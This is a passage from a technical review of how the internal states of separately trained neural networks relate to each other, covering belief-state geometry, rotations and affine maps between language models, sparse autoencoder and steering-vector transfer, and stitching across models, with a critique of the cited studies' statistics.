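The least-squares map recovers the beliefs best, but it relies on directions in which the states hardly vary and which hardly affect the output. The directions the network uses give a good but visibly less exact fit. One likely reason is that they hold log-probabilities, from which a linear map can only approximate the beliefs. Emneby and colleagues leave open why the nearly constant directions carry any information about beliefs. The least-squares map's reliance on those directions is a reason to use a ridge penalty when fitting one network to another, even when the data are plentiful.

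### Shapes that the next token does not determine

A second process in the study by Shai and colleagues provides a more informative test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, so a network can merge those states at its last layer without making worse predictions. No single layer of the trained transformer represented the beliefs well, but an affine map recovered them from the states of all layers joined into one vector. Distances between the mapped states agreed closely with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

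Good predictions do not require such a linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer by Rick Goldstein that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear arrangement in the trained network is therefore evidence about what training produces.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the work to recurrent networks and to processes that no finite set of hidden states can generate. One of these processes, Bloch Walk, can be described compactly as repeated measurements of a single quantum bit, and beliefs about its state fill a disc. Another, Moon, has no finite classical or quantum description, but a more general kind of model describes it with three numbers. The networks are ordinary, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the shortest description.

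The researchers trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, then fitted an affine map from the activations of all layers together to the predicted beliefs. For transformers and LSTMs on all three processes, including Mess3, the angles between mapped states matched the angles between beliefs with an R² of 0.99 or more. The fit was much worse for untrained networks. It was also much worse for an alternative set of beliefs from a model that uses only the last three tokens, with an R² of 0.36 to 0.88. That alternative is a fairly weak comparison, but the agreement across architectures is striking.

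Natural text gives a much looser fit. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while its internal states were nudged along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and fitted its states to the beliefs of an ideal observer. The fit reached an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only a little from learning the ring.

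### Sharing a shape without matching overall

If XW_A + b_A and YW_B + b_B both equal the same shape, such as the Mess3 fractal, then both networks contain the same arrangement of inputs, whatever else they encode. An affine fit between their complete states can still be poor. Suppose each network varies equally in 64 directions, of which two hold the fractal and the other 62 are unrelated between the networks. The best affine map from one network to the other then has an R² of 2/64, or about 0.03. When theory supplies a target shape, fitting each network to it is a much more sensitive test than fitting the networks to each other.

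### What a linear fit adds at each layer

At the last layer, an affine fit between two networks mainly compares their outputs. If the diversity condition holds, each network's last state is a linear function of its log-probability differences, and vice versa. Predicting B's states from A's is then equivalent to predicting B's log-probability differences from A's, except for how the errors are weighted. Researchers learn almost nothing new from the fit if they already know that the log-probabilities agree, but if they know only that the KL divergence is small, they learn whether the networks also agree about improbable outputs.

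Equal outputs put no comparable constraint on earlier layers. One network could apply a nonlinear transformation to its states at layer 5 and undo it at layer 6. A linear fit at layer 5 would then fail even though the outputs stayed the same. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending their theory to intermediate layers as an open problem. A good linear fit between the middle layers of two networks is therefore evidence of something that their outputs do not explain, such as a shared tendency of training. A good fit at the first layers is less informative because they still largely hold the input. A good fit just below the last layer is also less informative, because each transformer block only adds to the residual stream and much of the final vector is already there.

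The theorem also gives no reason to expect the representations of a vision model and a language model to agree, because the two models have no outputs in common, so the similarities discussed in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis need a different explanation.

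## What has been found between separately trained language models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tests whether a rotation can translate between separately trained transformers. It uses nine public copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained with different random seeds, and a toy model small enough to inspect weight by weight. The Pythia copies suit the test because they share a design and their residual streams all hold 512 numbers per token.

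### Sparse autoencoders before and after a rotation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Its encoder identifies which features are active, and its decoder adds them up to rebuild the state. Researchers use the features to interpret a model, so they would like a dictionary learned from one copy to work on another.

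The toy model has two layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and about 104,000 parameters. It takes strings of three kinds of brackets as input and must output how many brackets are open and whether the string is still valid. McCann trained five toy models with the same frozen input and output weights, and another five independently.

For each pair of models, A and B, McCann trained an SAE on A's states and applied it to B's, first unchanged and then after a Procrustes rotation onto A's states for the same text. The table gives the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed. A negative value means the SAE did worse than always guessing the average state.

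| Models | B's states as they are | B's states after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared input and output weights | Negative at every internal layer | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Toy, trained independently | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

On the toy models with shared weights, the rotated score was within 0.025 of the score for A's own states. On Pythia, the rotated score was highest in the middle layers and lowest before the first block, where the states vary in very few directions. McCann fitted a separate R at each layer, so the result shows the looser kind of agreement between transformers, which doesn't require one rotation to fit the whole network.

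The score compares the SAE's output with its input, so B's rotated state can score well without matching A's state for the same text. On the toy model, the SAE even rebuilt random Gaussian vectors with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as they had the right mean and covariance. To recover the score, a rotation therefore mainly has to align B's high-variance directions with A's. Repeating the test with a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs would show how much of the recovery depends on the two models representing the same text similarly.

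A more demanding test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. McCann ran one SAE on both sets of states and correlated each feature's activity between the two models. The ranges below cover the averages at different layers.

| Models | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared input and output weights | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

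The rotation clearly helps, but much remains unexplained. A correlation of 0.44 means that activity in one Pythia copy accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the other. Depending on the layer, only 15% to 51% of the features reached a correlation of 0.5. McCann calls the remainder small, which seems inconsistent with these figures. Some of it may come from the encoder, which switches features on and off at a threshold and so can turn a small error in a state into a large change in activity. The rest would be a difference between the models that no rotation removes. Repeating the test with an affine map would help to separate these two sources.

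McCann also found that, in the original coordinates, each decoder direction from one Pythia copy had a close partner in another copy's dictionary, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93 in the intermediate layers. McCann concludes that the decoders agree and only the encoders fail to transfer, but this similarity is difficult to reconcile with a large rotation. If B's states are a randomly rotated version of A's, the directions that reconstruct them should have rotated too. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. One possible explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random dictionary and many of its directions barely moved during training. This would fit the toy SAE's success on random vectors.

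The claim that the toy transformers compute the same function "up to" a rotation holds roughly for their states, but not for how they produce those states. McCann took two models with shared input and output weights and searched for the reordering of heads and units, and the rotation of the residual stream, that brought their weights closest together. The largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix was still 0.26–0.30, against a target of 0.001 set in advance. One model's weights also poorly predicted the effect of removing each of ten components from another (correlations of 0.52–0.69), although the models' outputs were nearly identical.

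A rotation also relates different stages of a single training run. McCann compared a fully trained Pythia copy with its own checkpoint from step 3,000 of 143,000. An SAE trained on one and applied to the other's states scored −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann treats it as the least certain.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its output. A common choice is the difference between the average states for two kinds of text, such as positive and negative sentences. McCann built several steering vectors from a model trained with one random seed and added them, without rotation, to the hidden states of the models trained with other seeds.

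In the toy models with shared output weights, a vector that changed the reported bracket depth worked almost equally well in every seed. A second vector needed about four times the dose in the other seeds, and a third disturbed the other seeds at a dose that had no effect on its own. In Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the outputs of other copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of their own copy. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the Pythia figures are KL divergences, which are never negative and so cannot show whether the vectors pushed the output in the opposite direction.

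Different coordinates in the copies would explain these failures, but the failures do not show that rotating the vectors would fix the problem. The paper's abstract lists steering vectors among the things that one rotation can transfer, but the experiments use only unrotated vectors. McCann's post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists an improvement after rotation as a prediction. This is plausible because Sudakov and colleagues cite several earlier studies that transferred steering between models with learned maps. It would also be easy to test. If R maps B's states onto A's, a vector v from A becomes vRᵀ in B, and its effect there should be close to that of v in A and unlike that of a random vector of the same length.

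### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann also claims that R is drawn uniformly at random from all possible rotations, and asks for scrutiny of this claim in particular. If this is right, the axes of one copy carry no information about the axes of another.

The main evidence is that R lies as far from the identity matrix as a random rotation should. The expected distance is √(2d), or 32.00 for d = 512, and the average over 56 fits was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R, which give its rotation angles, were also spread evenly around the unit circle, as they are for random rotations.

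A matrix with nothing random about it passes both checks. Consider the cyclic shift that moves unit 1 to unit 2, unit 2 to unit 3 and so on, with the last unit moving to the first. For any orthogonal matrix,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R.

The shift has only zeros on its diagonal, so its trace is 0 and its distance from the identity is exactly √(2d). Its eigenvalues are the d solutions of z^d = 1, which are evenly spaced around the unit circle. For d = 512 the shift is a reflection, but reversing the sign of one unit makes it a rotation without changing either result. The two checks also overlap, because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. Evenly spread eigenvalues therefore give a trace close to 0 and a distance close to √(2d).

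The statistical test of the eigenvalues also adds little. It gave p ≈ 1.000 for all 56 fits, but it assumes the eigenvalues are independent. The eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another, so they are more evenly spaced than independent draws, and this pushes p towards 1.

A separate check rules out the cyclic shift. McCann searched for the permutation P closest to each R and found an average distance of 29.6. The distance would be 0 for a cyclic shift and about 22.6 for a permutation with half its signs reversed, so R is not close to a reordering of the units, with or without some signs reversed.

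McCann attributes the small drop from 32.0 to 29.6 to the search, which would find a slightly closer permutation for any random matrix. A rough calculation suggests that the drop is a little too large for that. If m is the average entry of R at the positions that P selects, then ‖R − P‖² = 1,024(1 − m), so a distance of 29.6 gives m = 0.144. In a uniformly random rotation of this size, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.135. Even if P could select the largest entry in every row, the distance would be about 29.8, and the variation between the 56 fits was only 0.03. Near-perfect matches on roughly ten of the 512 axes, perhaps those with very large activations in both copies, would account for the difference. The evidence is weak because it rests on one rounded number, but it suggests that R is not completely random.

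The independently trained toy models are a clearer exception. Their distances from the identity ranged from 10.80 to 11.25, which McCann counts as matching the expected 11.31 to within 5%. But a distance of 10.80 corresponds to a trace of 5.7, and the trace of a random rotation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only about 1. Being within 5% of the expected distance is therefore a weak standard. The likely reason for the large trace is harmless, which is that all the toy models receive each token's position as the same six fixed numbers, and this ties some of their axes together.

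All these checks treat every direction of R equally, whether or not the data determine it. As the section on fitting explains, R is arbitrary in directions where the states do not vary and determined by noise in directions where they barely vary. In the single-language models that Zhou and colleagues studied, sentence states effectively used only 43 to 67 of 768 directions. If the same were true of the Pythia copies, most of R's eigenvalues would reflect noise and look random however the models were related. A better test would keep only the principal components that the data cover well and examine the individual entries of R, because eigenvalues do not show which axes R connects.

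### Do the models share any axes?

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the axes more directly. They gave 627 sentences to 12 language models from six families, including Mamba models, which are not transformers. For each unit of one model, they found the unit of another whose activity had the strongest correlation with it, and then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for matching. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's states.

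In 12 pairs of models that all included Pythia-160M, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 for the rotated ones. The score for rotated axes is well above zero because it uses each unit's best match among hundreds of candidates. The difference of 0.021 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.027) is small, but the original axes scored higher in every pair. The pairs are not independent, since they share a model. However, the original axes also had an advantage when de Varda and colleagues matched the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Rotation lowered those correlations by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another, and they fell for every model in both.

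A rotation chosen to maximise the match between units still scored much higher than the original axes for every model, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". They note that the original axes are much closer to the best rotation in image networks.

The preference for particular axes appears mostly during training. In comparisons between Pythia models trained from different seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not distinguishable from zero. By the end of training it was 0.009 to 0.017. de Varda and colleagues suggest the cause may be Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

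The claim that R is uniformly random, taken literally, conflicts with this result. If R were uniformly random, rotating one model again would produce another uniformly random R, and the average match between units would stay the same. The seed comparisons included models of 70 million parameters, the size that McCann tested, so a difference in scale does not explain the conflict. But both studies find that separately trained models need a substantial rotation to match. The distance and eigenvalue checks could not detect a slight preference for certain axes, so McCann's measurements and those of de Varda and colleagues can both be right. The rotation probably looks nearly random, with a small learned tendency for the axes to correspond.

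### Models trained on different languages

Zhou and colleagues compared nine models, each trained on a different language, whereas models that differ only in random seed learn from the same kind of text. For every pair of languages, they collected about 5,000 translated sentences, fitted maps between the two models on 80% of them, and tested whether the maps placed each remaining sentence nearest its own translation. The table gives averages over all 36 pairs at the final layer.

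| Map | Translation found | Translation found, larger pool | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

In every pair of languages, the rotation found more translations but the affine map had the lower squared error. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rotation found more because the search depends on the angles between states, which a rotation preserves. An affine map can reduce its squared error by shrinking the directions it predicts badly, which changes the angles. Its roughly 590,000 parameters also have to be estimated from some 4,000 sentences, so some of its disadvantage may come from noise, even with the ridge penalty they used.

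Finding the right translation requires little agreement between states. At layer 8 of 12, for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the mismatch left after rotation was 0.79 to 0.93 times as large as the target matrix, so the rotation accounted for about 14–38% of the summed squares. Yet in the middle layers, the closest sentence after rotation was the right translation for 92–99% of sentences in these four pairs, even with the larger pool. This is possible because a translation only has to be closer than the other sentences, which are usually about something else.

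Zhou and colleagues argue that the remaining mismatch has little effect because most of it lies in directions where the target varies little. Low variance alone doesn't establish this, because a network can answer from a low-variance unit, as in the earlier example. The researchers therefore also tested the rotation by activation patching, using prompts about capitals like the earlier ones about France and Italy. They took states from the English model, applied the rotations already fitted to whole sentences, and patched every layer from a chosen starting point to the last.

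With five target languages, the patch made the capital of the country in the English prompt more probable in 66–85% of cases. A state from the target model itself did so in 76–98% of cases, while random states with matching mean and covariance did so about half the time. Unrotated English states did worse than random ones. The choice of starting layer favoured the rotation, because the researchers picked the best layer for each language. But with the starting layer fixed in advance, English-to-German patches still worked for seven kinds of fact:

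| Fact | Cases | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 870 | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| City and country | 870 | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Landmark and city | 450 | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Country and continent | 398 | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Work and author | 132 | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| Work and composer | 56 | 75% | 79% | 64% |
| Invention and inventor | 56 | 55% | 70% | 39% |

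This is good evidence that the rotation carries usable information, since it works on a new task and at a new position in the text. The measure is fairly lenient, though. Zhou and colleagues describe the patch as flipping the German model's prediction, but they count a success whenever the new answer becomes more probable, even if the original answer remains the most probable. When they applied a stricter criterion to the affine map, requiring the new answer's probability to rise more than the original's, the map failed because it raised the probability of both capitals, and often raised the original's more. Success rates for the rotation under the stricter criterion would make the result easier to interpret.

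The similarity also appears in five larger models outside this family, which come from separate research groups, are for different languages, and have about a billion parameters each. Their average CKA at the last layer was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences. In the original nine models, CKA rose with the amount of training text and was lower for languages with less similar grammar.

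A rotation can also align the token embeddings of different language models, which are the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any context is added. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) examines what these vectors have in common across models, both overall and in small neighbourhoods. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a rotation fitted to 194 French–English word pairs aligned a small French model's vectors with GPT-2's and gave the right translation for 69% of 48 new words. The figure was only 25% with an English model that had failed to learn English grammar. The paper concludes that alignment improves with grammatical ability, but with only two English models, other differences between them could explain the result.

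### Reading one model's states with another's output layer

*Ventriloquist LLMs* tests maps between the final hidden states of two models by using them to generate text. At each step, a source model processes the text so far, an affine map converts its final hidden state, and the second model's output layer turns the converted state into the next token. The second model's other layers are not used. The table gives accuracy on 100 four-option multiple-choice questions.

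| Source model | Its own accuracy | Output layer from | Accuracy after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | Llama-3-8B | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | Gemma-3-270M | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | Qwen2.5-7B | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42% | Qwen2.5-7B | 28% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 22% | Llama-3-8B | 20% |

The paper reports that mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one works better than the reverse. This is expected because the source model does all the computation before the output layer, and the other model supplies only that layer. The smallest Gemma model scores at chance even without the mapping, so its results in the last row can't show how well the map works. The larger losses when Llama models use Qwen's output layer are some evidence of a real asymmetry, but with 100 questions, each figure is uncertain by several percentage points.

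The combined models did worse on longer answers. In the best pairs, human judges gave their text an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good single models. Among 23 pairs whose source models had at least 4 billion parameters, text quality correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two tokenizers split text in the same places. The tokenizers agreed on at least 67% of tokens in every good pair and at most 24% in every failed pair.

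These results fit the theorem that equal output probabilities imply a linear map between final states. Models with the same tokens and similar predictions come closest to meeting its conditions. The study's token pairing may also contribute to the results, because it matches some states computed from different input characters, and this happens more often when the tokenizers differ.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* also argues that models are compatible only in their last one or two layers. When it repeated the experiment between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the depth, accuracy was 0%. But it sent each converted state straight to the output layer, which is trained to read final states. Llama's own state from a quarter of the way through might fail this test too, so the result does not show that the middle layers are incompatible. Passing the converted state through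 the rest of the target model's layers, as in ordinary stitching, would be a fairer test.

The study also reports that the maps fitted the middle layers to machine precision. A linear map could hardly fit real states exactly with 1.55 million pairs of tokens and only a few thousand numbers per state. The reported precision probably describes how accurately the computer solved the equations, not how well the maps fitted.

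Evidence on the middle layers is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that rotations worked best there, but Gabriel and colleagues, who compared five dissimilar models, found that rotations worked well only at the final layer. Zhou's single-language models had identical designs, and the rotations between them were fitted on about 4,000 sentences. Gabriel's models came from four organisations, and that study used 128 texts. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

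### Different families and different subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, compared five larger "teacher" models with four smaller "students". At the last token of each question, they predicted the student's state from the teacher's. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table gives the average explained variance over the 20 pairs for layers three-quarters of the way through each model.

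| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Affine, with ridge penalty | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Rotation alone | −0.56 | −1.29 |
| Affine, shuffled pairs | −0.27 | −0.22 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models are compatible up to an affine map but not up to a rotation. The comparison puts the rotation at an unfair disadvantage because it was fitted without a translation or a scale. Suppose the teacher's states have k times the variance of the student's, and let s be the normalised Procrustes score. Without a scale, the rotation's R² is 2s√k − k. If s is 0.5 and k is 2, this is −0.59, close to the figure for TruthfulQA, but with the best scale the same rotation has an R² of 0.25. Leaving out the translation can lower the score further, because the rotation must then also fit the difference between the models' average states. The result therefore does not establish that the relationship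 is far from a rotation, although it is consistent with that.

The maps failed when tested on a subject other than the one they were fitted on. A map fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of −3.83 on GSM8K, and one fitted on GSM8K had −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of the state space. A simpler explanation could be that they fitted each map on only 200 questions, which determine it in at most 199 directions, and a new subject may need other directions. The average state may also differ between subjects, which would add the same error to every prediction. Subtracting each subject's mean before scoring would remove that error.

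A map fitted on a restricted set of texts may work less well on other kinds of text, though. The rotations of Gabriel and colleagues carried over to ordinary English sentences with unfamiliar grammar, but not to mathematical or logical notation. *Ventriloquist LLMs* fitted affine maps between embedding models on general text from Wikipedia and film reviews. Classifying news by topic through these maps was 71–86% accurate, compared with 92–93% for a classifier on the target model's own states. The drop was much larger for sorting questions by type, from 95–97% to 58–66%.

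Armstrong and colleagues also used the maps to correct students' mistakes. On questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student did not, they blended the converted teacher state into the student's own. The best setting for each pair corrected 14–50% of TruthfulQA mistakes and 9–43% of GSM8K mistakes. These figures are probably too high, because each setting was the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths. On GSM8K, the best strength was almost always the weakest, with a weight of only 25% on the teacher's state. Blending in random vectors of the same size would show how many corrections come merely from disturbing the student.

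The explained variance did not predict the number of corrections (correlation of −0.07). This agrees with the earlier evidence that a close fit need not preserve what a network uses, but the test was not very sensitive because the best R² for each pair varied only between 0.62 and 0.68.

One of the teachers was Llama-3-70B, and *Ventriloquist LLMs* included models of up to 32 billion parameters. Linear maps therefore find some common structure above 10 billion parameters, although Llama-3-70B was a less effective teacher than its 8-billion-parameter relative. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to its much wider states and to running it at reduced numerical precision. Neither study compares copies of one large model trained from different random seeds. McCann says the main remaining test is to try rotation between models of that size.

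### Matching layers and longer paths

All these comparisons pair layers in advance or try several pairings. Sudakov and colleagues instead learned a weighted mixture of source layers for each target layer, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These mixtures show more directly which layers correspond. As the target layer became deeper, the weights shifted steadily to deeper source layers, so the models seem to pass through similar stages in a similar order. But each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers, so one model may do in one layer what another does over several.

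For models of different depths, the correspondence between layers also deviated from a straight line around the middle of the network. It was less clear whenever one of the models was Gemma. Letting the weights vary with the prompt improved the predictions, so there may be no single correct pairing of layers for two models.

The learned maps were somewhat better at transferring a linear readout between models. Sudakov and colleagues trained the readout to detect when one model was about to give a false answer, then applied it to the converted states of another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the readout scored 0.68 for models of similar size, compared with 0.65 when the same method paired layers by relative depth and 0.59 with a separate linear regression for each pair of layers. The regressions were trained on only about a thousand conversations, so overfitting may explain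 part of their lower score.

One token's path through the layers is short, and both models can process the same input. Reasoning models are harder to compare because they write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Armstrong and colleagues generated at most 100 tokens per answer and left open whether their method would work once a long chain of reasoning fills the context. The first difficulty is matching the states, since two models that reason freely write different texts. Giving both models the same written solution would match the tokens, but at least one model would then be processing reasoning it did not produce.
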